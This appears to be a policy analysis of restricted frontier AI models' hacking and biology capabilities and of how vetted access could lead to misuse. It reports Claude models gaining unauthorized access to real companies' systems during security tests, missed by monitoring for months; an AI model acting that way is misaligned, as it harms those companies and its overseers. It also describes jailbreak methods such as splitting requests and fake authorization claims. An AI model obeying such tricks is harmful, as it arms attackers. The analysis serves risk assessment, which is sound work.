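Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a test that measures finding flaws separately from exploiting them. Testers gave each model about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects, with no hint about where a flaw might be. Opus 5, which is on general sale, found a flaw in 79.4% of trials, about the same as Mythos 5 (80.0%) and Mythos 5.1 (78.7%). To get the top score, a model also had to take control of what the program did next. Opus 5 did this in 4 trials, Mythos 5 in 13, and Mythos 5.1 in 17, which is still only about 2% of the entry points.

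For a second test, Anthropic worked with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to collect crashes that an older model had found in Firefox 147. It then asked newer models to turn them into exploits. Opus 5, the cheaper model, got at least halfway in 87.2% of its 250 trials, almost as often as Mythos 5 (90.0%). But it produced a complete exploit in only 52.4%, against 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 98.0% for Mythos 5.1, so most of its failures came after the halfway point. The test left out the browser's sandbox (a barrier that confines a program that has been taken over) and several other defences, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an attack on a real Firefox user would work.

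The pattern goes back to Mythos Preview. ExploitBench, a public test, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. All the language models tested could trigger the flaws. According to Anthropic, only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress inside V8's own sandbox, and only Mythos Preview broke out of it. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and had the test's creators verify the results. In September, Mythos 5.1 ran arbitrary code in 222 of 410 attempts.

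Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold to the public, was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the true difference could be small, but Epoch AI also pointed to newer, harder tests on which Mythos Preview was clearly better.

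The index also clears up an argument from the spring, when several commentators said that GPT-5.5 was just as good as Mythos Preview. Some of the tests they cited used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 but weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Other tests were so easy for both models that they couldn't show which was better.

A model's ability to do the last step, turning a flaw into a working exploit, matters most for people who could not do it themselves. Anthropic reports that some of its engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way to run code on somebody else's machine, and had a working exploit by morning. This is an anecdote from the company that makes the model, and engineers at an AI company are not typical novices. Still, a month earlier Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far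 better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Skilled attackers could already write exploits by hand, so the model probably mostly saves them time.

### A simulated attack on a company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests that cover more than exploits. In its best-known cyber range (a simulated network for practice attacks), The Last Ones, an attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

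AISI reported in the spring that the stronger version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per model, chance alone could easily produce that difference. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5's result may matter more for marginal risk, because anyone could buy access to that model. A criminal who got past its safeguards already had a model that could sometimes carry out a full network attack on its own.

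These networks are easier to attack than a well-run company's, because nobody defends them during the attack and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. This affects both models, so comparing them is more useful than looking at either success rate alone. A quieter or more careful model might have a real-world advantage that the range cannot measure.

Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk. Models in this tier give real help with known attack techniques but depend on people to complete large operations. A model in the upper tier could run whole operations alone and develop new attack methods. Anthropic had not seen Mythos 5.1 develop any new methods, but wrote that the model was getting closer to the upper tier.

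### Could weaker models have found the same flaws?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it publicized several serious flaws the model had found, some of them many years old. The startup AISLE reported that even small open-weight models could recognize several of these flaws. If so, the discoveries are weaker evidence of Mythos's advantage over released models than they seemed, since almost anyone can run a small open-weight model.

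The objection is that AISLE knew where to look. Recognizing a flaw in a short, preselected piece of code is far easier than finding it among millions of lines. The replication is therefore stronger evidence the more code the models had to read and the fewer hints they received. The test also needs safe code as a control, because a model that labels everything as dangerous would flag every real flaw.

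Small models may still do much of the searching if somebody divides the work for them. A program can cut a large codebase into thousands of pieces and have a cheap model examine each one. Epoch AI similarly points out that defenders can search many parts of the code at once. Attackers can too, but they then have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's clearest advantage in finding flaws was that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, partly because it could write an exploit to check whether a flaw was real.

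Results from curl, a widely used data-transfer library, also suggest that older tools were already good. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners over the code before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily checked codebases in the world, so it may have had few flaws left for even a better model to find. We can therefore infer little from this result about ordinary company software that nobody has checked in years.

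Project Glasswing's partners reported many more flaws after they got Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from the model and how much from the money Anthropic spent on the search. A fair test would give Mythos and a public model the same code, budget and instructions. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos with Opus 5 is the closest to such a test, and it showed that the two models found flaws about equally well.

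### What Fable blocks, and whether the blocks hold

An ordinary customer does not get the abilities that these tests measure. Fable 5.2 blocks exploit writing and penetration testing. For such requests the customer gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had described as "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview", as CyberScoop noted. In June Opus 4.8 scored 16.6% on CyScenarioBench and Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, so the approved user's model succeeded more than twice as often. (These figures may not be comparable with the November ones.)

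Anthropic lets anyone use Fable to search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It began allowing this with Opus 5 and extended it to Fable 5.1 in September. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies ship most commercial software, because attackers are more likely to have only that form. This distinction makes sense for commercial products, but it protects open-source software less because attackers can download the source code as easily as defenders can.

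The blocking works in two stages. A detector reads signals from inside the model while it handles a request and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a second AI model, which decides whether to stop the conversation. With Fable 5.2, blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and about 40% in biology, according to Help Net Security.

Several groups have tried to break these safeguards. Before Fable 5's launch, outsiders competing for rewards from Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it over 6,500 requests. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone, but in four sessions it got one by splitting the work into requests that each looked harmless and having a weaker model supply the decisive parts. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could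 turn into a weapon. A third, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to ask Fable 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful answers to two.

Anthropic expects that, in the sessions where Trajectory Labs succeeded, weaker models would have done about as well without Fable's contribution. If that is right, the trick gives an attacker almost nothing. But Anthropic did not test this, and it would have been easy to do so by giving the weaker model the same tasks alone.

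OpenAI's safeguards did worse in at least one test. According to The Decoder, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify whether the final version was effective. Six hours of work by government specialists is a lot for an ordinary criminal but very little for a state or a professional gang, and anyone who finds such a jailbreak can share it.

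A full jailbreak of Fable 5.2 would erase Mythos 5.2's advantage, and even a full jailbreak of Opus 5.5 would leave an attacker only about nine points behind Mythos 5.2 on CyScenarioBench. Real jailbreaks may achieve less, slow the attacker down or get the attacker's account closed. Anthropic says it aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale. Someone misusing an approved account would face none of these drawbacks, though they would leave records under the organization's name.

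Lifting the classifiers does not remove the model's own refusals. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. But Anthropic found that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. This weakness is awkward in a model for security professionals, who have permission to attack the systems they test and will often say so.

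Criminals have already used such a claim with a publicly available tool. In August, hackers persuaded the AI agent in Cursor, a popular programming tool, that a break-in was only a simulation, and used it to attack seven companies, according to Mediasat. This is part of the existing risk, because the hackers did not need an approved account and refusing access to a bank or a security firm would not have stopped them.

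### Biology

Anthropic defines two levels of chemical and biological weapons risk from AI models. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could take the place of experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

Anthropic judged in September, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.2. Both models may be close to CB-2. In June Anthropic had called its judgement on Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. A capable state laboratory could therefore gain something from access to a model that has not reached CB-2.

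One reason for concern is a test on adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The variants were unpublished, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Mythos-class models outperformed specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Anthropic describes shell assembly as the virus's simplest trait to predict. Designing a dangerous virus would require much more, but similar skills could help somebody do it.

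The capability gap in biology looks even smaller than in cybersecurity. On a test of designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, according to Anthropic's November table. This is a test of drug design, so it is only indirect evidence about weapons. However, safeguards create a wide gap in access. Fable routes most biology research requests, including a great many harmless ones, to an older model, while approved life scientists get the full model.

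Much less is known about how much any of this helps someone working in a laboratory. Growing and handling a pathogen takes practical skill, so a good answer from a model may not be enough. Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial with 153 novices in February 2026, but it used models from mid-2025, before Anthropic had shown Mythos to anyone outside the company. Its result therefore cannot establish what Mythos 5.2 adds. For now, the evidence consists of written tests, expert exercises and Anthropic's own judgement. This is weaker than the evidence from hacking tests, where a program can check whether an exploit works.

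### How long does the lead last?

There are several estimates of how long the window lasts, and they measure different things:

| Estimate | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from 2025 | 6 to 10 months | How far open-weight models trailed closed ones on cyber tests |
| AISI, models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months | The same |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | About 7 months | Mythos Preview's lead over the trend on its cyber index |
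| Anthropic, June 2026 | 6 to 12 months | Time until many other companies have Mythos-class models |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | 63 days | Time until the public could buy a model of this class |

The open-weight lag matters most for serious misuse, because nobody can add safeguards to a model already on an attacker's machine. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this lag by matching an open-weight model to a closed model that performed about equally well and comparing their release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the second result less because AISI has only a few ranges to test on. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of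 the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

In the June dispute over Fable 5, Stamos vouched for GLM-5.2 before anyone had published an evaluation of its security capabilities. AISI later found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at best, so it was not a substitute for Mythos Preview.

Open-weight models are also cheap to run. A long run on AISI's range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Safeguards barely hindered the testers, who asked again when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task.

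If the lag of 4 to 7 months also held for Mythos Preview, an equally capable open-weight model would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI cautions against such projections. It measured how quickly open-weight models caught up with closed models released up to February, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps, which may take longer to copy. AISI tested only cybersecurity, so its results give no estimate for biology.

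Anthropic's 2 June forecast puts the arrival of many Mythos-class models between December 2026 and June 2027. Anthropic worried that other companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber may already be in the same class as Mythos, but criminals cannot buy it either, so it does not end the lead that restricted models have over released ones.

The 63 days understate how long partners had abilities the public lacked. The count starts at the announcement of Mythos Preview, several weeks after the first partners began using it. More importantly, the public got the model's programming and research abilities in June, but Fable 5 blocked the hacking skills, including writing exploits, that had led Anthropic to hold Mythos Preview back.

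Different abilities therefore became public at different times. From July, anyone could use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, and in Anthropic's tests it was about as good at this as Mythos 5. The restricted models' advantage in finding flaws lasted three to four months. Anthropic still required approval for writing exploits in November, seven months after the announcement. The advantage in writing exploits will last as long as Fable's safeguards hold and nobody else releases an equally capable model without such safeguards.

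### Why a short window can still matter

A lead of a few months may seem too short to worry about. If a criminal can get the same model in November anyway, giving somebody access in June might only bring some attacks forward. That would be a modest harm, because the total number of attacks would not rise.

Misuse during the window can cause harm that would never have happened otherwise, because defenders use that time to repair their software. An attack that works in June may fail in November because the company has fixed the flaw. The more flaws defenders fix during the window, the more of the harm from early misuse is additional. In June, Anthropic described checking, reporting and fixing flaws as the main bottleneck, so many flaws probably stay open for much of the window.

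The damage can also last longer than the window. A thief who copies a company's customer records in June still has them in November. An intruder who uses a new exploit to install a backdoor can return after the company fixes the original flaw. Biological damage can last far longer, because a pathogen that escapes or is deliberately released keeps spreading whatever happens to the model.

Each new model also renews the lead over open-weight models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, then launched Mythos 5 after 63 days, Mythos 5.1 after another 84 and Mythos 5.2 after another 69. These intervals are all shorter than four months, the low end of AISI's range for the open-weight lag, so each new model arrives before open-weight models catch up with the previous one. An organization that always has the newest Mythos with its safeguards lifted therefore stays ahead of what attackers can download,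 even if its lead with each model is short. A dishonest employee at an approved company can keep such a lead for years, much longer than someone who steals a password and uses it for a week.

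## By what routes could vetted access lead to misuse?

The two most obvious routes from vetted access to misuse are a dishonest employee and a stolen password. There are four others. A supplier or customer of the approved organization can gain access to the model. Someone can leak what the model has found, such as a list of unpatched flaws. A rival can train its own model on the restricted model's answers. If a recipient holds the weights, someone can steal them. The known cases with AI models have mostly involved curiosity, protest or commercial copying. No public evidence links any of them to a serious attack, so estimates of how much harm each route could cause are partly guesswork.

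### An approved employee misuses the model

An employee with a valid login can misuse Mythos without having to defeat any security. Mythos answers requests that Fable blocks, the traffic comes from a company Anthropic has approved, and writing exploits may be part of the employee's job. An ordinary programmer who misuses this access for crime gains more from it than a skilled penetration tester at the same firm who does the same.

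Approving one organization can give many people access. David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, said that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview across about 40 companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Lindner was estimating from outside, but 50 people at each company would make 2,000.

The clearest warning sign of misuse is the system a user targets. A bank's staff should be testing the bank's own systems, so an exploit for somebody else's router stands out. The target is less useful as a sign with penetration testers, because the AI developer can't easily tell which companies gave them permission. It is even less useful with open-source software, because a bank and a criminal may both want to find flaws in the Linux kernel. The employer can often notice misuse more easily than the developer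 can, since it knows what work it assigned.

Employers can also miss misuse by their own staff. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former general manager of Trenchant, pleaded guilty in the United States to stealing the company's hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker. Trenchant is a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris and builds such tools for governments. Prosecutors said the thefts and sales went on for about three years. The case did not involve AI, but Williams had presumably passed stricter checks than most users of a cyber programme will.

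If a developer notices an employee of a vetted organization misusing a model, it can close that employee's account in minutes. But closing an account works poorly against an intelligence agency whose policy is to attack others, because the staff misusing the model are doing their jobs.

### Stolen and shared logins

Criminals can buy compromised accounts for AI services on underground markets, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, which relays reporting by CNBC. A login from an approved company is worth far more to them than an ordinary customer's, because the developer has lifted some of the safeguards and their requests appear to come from a trusted company. An ordinary login gives them only the public product with its safeguards on, which is worth little more than a subscription.

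Someone who steals an employee's login has less time to misuse the model than a dishonest employee does, because the real user is still working and may notice requests he never made. The developer may also notice a login from a new country or a sudden change in the kind of work. Once either notices the theft, they can easily cancel that login without cutting off the rest of the company.

Approved users can also deliberately share their access. In November 2024, some of the artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, published a Hugging Face page that let anyone make videos with it. In an open letter, they complained that OpenAI was using artists for unpaid testing and publicity. OpenAI suspended the early-access programme after about three hours, so testers uninvolved in the protest lost access too. It released Sora to the public about two weeks later.

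The artists who leaked access to OpenAI's video generator while testing it did little harm, since the model is not a hacking tool and the public was about to get it anyway. A criminal background check would not have flagged them, because their motive was a grievance against the developer that they wanted people to notice. OpenAI learned of the leak quickly because the testers announced it, but someone who quietly lends a login to a friend is much harder to catch.

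### The Mythos Preview case

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The story relied on one unnamed person and documents Bloomberg had seen, and the group provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

The forum was a Discord chat channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, one of them had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for a company that evaluates the models. The group combined this access with an educated guess about where Anthropic hosted Mythos, based partly on details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training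 startup.

Bloomberg's source said that the group wanted to play with new models and not to do damage. According to the source, its members had used Mythos regularly for tasks like building simple websites, had sent it no cybersecurity requests, and were trying not to attract Anthropic's attention. The source also claimed that they had access to many other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic told CBS News only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through one of its vendors' environments, meaning the computer systems in which an outside contractor works with its models (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). It said it had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied in this statement that the group had used Mythos.

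The access lasted at least two weeks, from 7 April until Bloomberg published its story, when the group reportedly still had it. Nobody has publicly established when it ended. Jungco (2026) reported in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the full scope of the access was still unclear the day after Bloomberg's story. As of November, Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation.

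The evidence that the group got in is fairly good, because a live demonstration is hard to fake and Anthropic did not dispute it. There is much weaker evidence that the group did nothing harmful, since that claim comes from a person with an obvious reason to make it, and only Anthropic or the vendor could check it against the logs. No one has shown that the group had other unreleased models, or that no other group got in the same way.

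The members expected Anthropic to look for dangerous requests, so they sent harmless ones, and apparently nobody stopped them for two weeks. Monitoring that scans for hacking may miss a stranger who is building a website, but he gets almost nothing that a public model would not have given him. Someone who wanted exploits would have had to send the requests that the monitoring looks for, though he might have needed only one evening to get the exploits.

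Lindner went further, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get access, China already had it. He offered no evidence, and the forum had a member already working for a contractor, an advantage that a foreign intelligence service might lack. Still, such a service has far more money and patience than a few hobbyists, and would not have shown its success to a journalist. The case therefore makes secret access by a state more plausible but does not show that it happened.

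### Suppliers, customers and owners

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the failure to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a vendor with access. The vendor apparently had access because it evaluated models for Anthropic, not as one of the 50 or so organizations in Project Glasswing, so a list of Glasswing members would not have included the only organization through which outsiders are known to have gained access.

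Each approved organization also has its own contractors. If 50 organizations each let five suppliers into the systems where they use the model, any of 300 organizations could lose control of access to it. The number of approved organizations is therefore only a lower limit on exposure, and the number of people and systems with working access is a better measure.

The case also weakens the argument that Glasswing caused the leak, because Anthropic would probably have hired the contractor even if it had given no partners access to Mythos. This access is therefore mostly part of the baseline risk from staff and contractors. The programme may have contributed by making Mythos famous. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck told SiliconANGLE, in *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), that Anthropic's marketing had effectively challenged outsiders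 to get in.

According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the thieves who took the data from Mercor got in through LiteLLM, a compromised open-source tool. An attack on free software thus helped strangers find a restricted model at another company, and no developer can vet every program that its partners' suppliers use.

A separate set of accidents shows that a problem in a partner's environment can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during security tests. One outside partner had built all four tests and mistakenly connected them to the open internet. Nobody was misusing the models. Anthropic had the transcripts, but its first search, which covered about 141,000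 of them, missed an incident from January that it found only in August, while preparing records for METR. If a developer can overlook a break-in by its own model for seven months, it can presumably also overlook a careful human misuser.

An approved organization's owners and business partners can also raise concern, even without evidence of misuse. SK Telecom, a South Korean telephone company, had access to Mythos through Glasswing. According to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, which relays a WIRED report, the White House told Anthropic to cut the company off, and Anthropic did so right away. SK Telecom denied any connection to China, though its parent group has large business interests there. The Decoder's account contains no evidence that anyone misused the model or passed it on.

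Customers of an approved organization are harder for the developer to identify. When a security vendor builds a restricted model into its product, the developer receives requests from the vendor's account and may not know who typed them. A customer who can steer the model through the product gets some of the vendor's access without applying for it. The developer can cut off the vendor's access, but then every honest customer loses the product too.

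An intermediary can also hide who it is. Anthropic accused MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, of using an undisclosed shell company to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. A shell company that passed the checks for a cyber programme could resell access to a far more dangerous model in the same way.

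### What the model found leaks out

A criminal who has a list of unpatched flaws may not need the model that found them. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs in its critical systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

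An approved user who finds a flaw has to tell whoever maintains the software, often another company or a volunteer project, so that it can be fixed. They discuss the flaw by email, record it in a bug tracker and share it with the people who test the fix. Somebody can steal or sell the information at any of these points, and most of the people involved have never applied for access to the model. The fix also reveals information about the flaw, because an attacker can compare the new version of the program with the old one to see what changed.

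How much a leak adds to the risk of misuse depends on what leaks. Public models now search source code for flaws about as well as Mythos 5, so a leaked list of flaws in open-source code mostly saves an attacker time and computing costs. A list of flaws in a company's private code is worth more, because outsiders can't search code they don't have. A working exploit is probably the most valuable, because restricted models are still clearly better than public ones at writing exploits.

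The developer may never learn of such a leak, because the theft takes place on somebody else's computers and leaves no trace in the model's logs. The first sign may be an attack that uses an unpublished flaw. Investigators would struggle to tell whether that flaw was leaked or discovered independently, since two people will often find the same flaw when several capable models are searching the same code.

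Nobody can take back leaked information about a software flaw, but it becomes less useful to attackers as people install the fix. A browser can update itself within days, while a hospital may leave old equipment unpatched for years. Fortune's (2026) coverage of the Discord group raised the concern that AI now finds and exploits flaws too quickly for defenders to keep up. If so, leaked details are most dangerous in the first days, when hardly anyone has installed the fix.

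### Copying the model through its answers

Someone can copy a strong model's abilities by sending it a very large number of questions, saving the answers and training a weaker model to give similar ones. The weaker model usually learns more if the copier can also get the strong model's step-by-step reasoning. The copier never gets the weights, and the copy normally gains only part of the original's ability.

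Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from February, accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In October Anthropic named seven laboratories and gave much larger numbers, as Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reported:

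| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | June and July 2026 |

These are one competitor's accusations against others, and outsiders cannot check the counts. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to CNBC's requests for comment, according to Adevărul.

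Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, named two warning signs: accounts that send thousands of requests where a normal user sends dozens, and a large number of new accounts appearing at once. A copier can avoid the first by spreading requests across many accounts. Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. Zhipu used 273 accounts for one campaign and averaged about 280 requests per account per day. Klein conceded that stopping the copying completely is very hard, but thought that slowing it down was worth the effort.

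All of this happened through ordinary accounts, so vetted access did not cause it. According to Infobae's coverage of the October report, Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, found the defences too hard to get past and moved on to Opus 4.6. Fable's safeguards apparently protected it against copying as well as direct misuse. But an approved organization gets a model with those safeguards lifted, so the model's answers include the exploits that Zhipu could not get.

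Heavy use would also be less suspicious. A company that scans millions of lines of code sends automated requests day and night, so a copier could hide among its traffic and would need one account instead of thousands. But a developer knows its approved organizations by name and can look closely at each one. Copying also tends to leave a pattern. Anthropic says Alibaba's operators attached the same instruction to every request to make Claude reveal its reasoning. A bank looking for flaws in its payment system has no obvious reason to do that.

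A company can train on a model's outputs without being a customer of the developer. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic alleged SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. A rival laboratory might therefore want to buy the records of Mythos sessions that an approved organization stores. If a supplier steals those records, the developer sees only the legitimate requests that produced them.

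The developer may not have kept its own copy either. In September Anthropic introduced a system for business customers that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Customers with secrets to protect have good reason to want this. But without transcripts to review later, the monitoring presumably has to catch copying as it happens.

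A successful copy of a model could do more damage than a stolen login. Anthropic warned in February that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If the copier published the weights, anyone could use whatever skills the copy had learned, and defenders relying on a head start would lose it early. So far, copying does not fully explain how well Chinese open-weight models do on hacking tests. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so most of the copying that Anthropic dates to June and July probably came too late to help it, though earlier copying might have helped.

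### Stealing the weights from a recipient

The best-known example is still the leak of the LLaMA models, which Meta had given to approved researchers. About a week after Meta announced the models on 24 February 2023, somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could not delete those on people's own computers. Meta could therefore no longer control who had the models. The leak did little harm, because LLaMA was fairly weak by today's standards and Meta gave away its successor, Llama 2, that July.

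A French developer, Mistral, had a similar experience with a business customer. In January 2024 a model of unknown origin appeared online, and people noticed how much it resembled Mistral's own. Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an older model. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace the source of a leak but can't undo it.

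A thief needs expensive hardware to run a stolen model, which favours states and well-funded gangs, at least until people find ways to shrink the model. Publishing the weights would expose the theft, but a state that wanted the model for itself would keep quiet. The developer might then notice only an unusually large data transfer, or nothing at all.

Most members of the cyber programmes use the model through an API and do not hold its weights. The weights could be stolen from the few companies that run the model on their own machines, such as cloud providers, and from any agency that insists on running it in a closed network. The chance of theft may therefore rise a good deal with one more recipient that hosts the model, but it barely changes with a hundred more banks that use the API.

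### Which routes can the developer reverse?

Misuse through an account is the easiest kind to stop. Anthropic cut off SK Telecom as soon as the White House asked, and after the government's order on 12 June it removed some users while keeping others. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access, but Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, could still use Mythos Preview a week later. A developer can act within hours once it knows whom to remove. In the Discord case, removal took at least two weeks because it was hard to identify the users.

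From the most reversible to the least, the routes rank roughly like this:

| Route | What the developer can still stop | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by an employee, a thief or a supplier through an account | All further use | Exploits and flaw lists already saved |
| Leaked details of flaws | Nothing directly, but patches reduce the value | Attacks on systems that nobody has patched |
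| Copying through answers | Further collection of answers | What the copy has already learned |
| Stolen weights | Nothing | The whole model |

The account routes are probably also the most common, since every approved organization has logins and very few hold weights. The developer should therefore be able to end most incidents by cutting off access. But if a misuser saves an exploit before losing access, the case moves down a row in the table, because closing the account does not protect the company he attacks with it.

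The order of these routes would be different for biology. Leaked details of a software flaw lose their value as people patch it, but nobody can immunize a population against a newly designed pathogen in a few weeks. If an approved laboratory's model produced a workable design for such a pathogen and the design leaked, that would be about as hard to recover from as the loss of the weights.

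## How does the risk differ between companies, agencies, auditors and researchers?

Most people who can use restricted models work for companies, so most ordinary misuse, whether by dishonest employees or through stolen logins, will probably happen there. Auditors are far fewer but often get a version with no safeguards. Government agency staff who do harm may be following orders. Researchers are still a small group, and the main worry about them is biological misuse, which should be rare but could be very serious.

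| | Companies | Agencies | Auditors | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | From slightly relaxed safeguards to nearly full hacking ability | Similar, sometimes on closed networks | Safeguards off, sometimes a view inside the model | Safeguards off in one field |
| People with access | Probably thousands | Mostly unknown | Few | Few, but growing |
| Likely reason for misuse | Money or a grudge | Official policy | Money, curiosity or rivalry | Ideology, grievance or curiosity |
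| Outside scrutiny | Employer and developer | Courts and legislators, often not the developer | Developer | Institution and developer |
| Ability without the model | High at security firms, lower elsewhere | Very high in large states | High | High among specialists |

These are rough judgements, and some of the largest differences are within a group.

### Companies

How much a company gains from approval depends on its line of work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten simulated attacks from CyScenarioBench, five times each. Anthropic set the safeguards as each kind of customer would meet them:

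| Customer | Runs with a block | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The 34 completed attacks amount to a 68% success rate, almost the same as Opus 5.5's score with its safeguards off. A penetration-testing firm with Red Team Access therefore gets nearly all of the model's hacking ability, while a bank's security team with Defense Access gets very little. The test had only ten scenarios, and a patient user might get past some blocks by rewording a request. Still, the difference is so large that ten approved testing firms may well add more risk than a hundred approved banks.

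A security firm also holds information that makes attacks easier, such as plans of its clients' networks, passwords they lent it for a test, and reports on flaws they have not fixed yet. An intruder who took over the firm's computers could get both access to the model and a list of targets. If the firm had 200 clients, all of them would be exposed. An intruder at a bank would typically get the weaker tier of access and inside knowledge of only that bank.

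The firm's own testers could already write exploits, so they gain less than the thief would, and they would lose their careers if caught. Both facts lower the risk but don't remove it. One of Trenchant's own managers, for example, sold the company's hacking tools.

Approved companies may also compete with one another. Apple, Google and Microsoft, all partners in Project Glasswing, make rival browsers and operating systems, and any of them could use Mythos to search a competitor's product for flaws. Reporting the flaws privately would help the competitor's customers, but the company could instead keep them secret or publish them when they would embarrass the competitor, without breaking into anything. Competitors in the programme can protect themselves by searching their own products first, so the harm would fall mostly on firms without access, such as small software makers. This is mainly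 a problem of fair competition, though criminals can also use a flaw published before a fix is ready.

Google also develops its own frontier models. It could in principle train them on Mythos's answers, but it would gain less from that than a weaker laboratory would.

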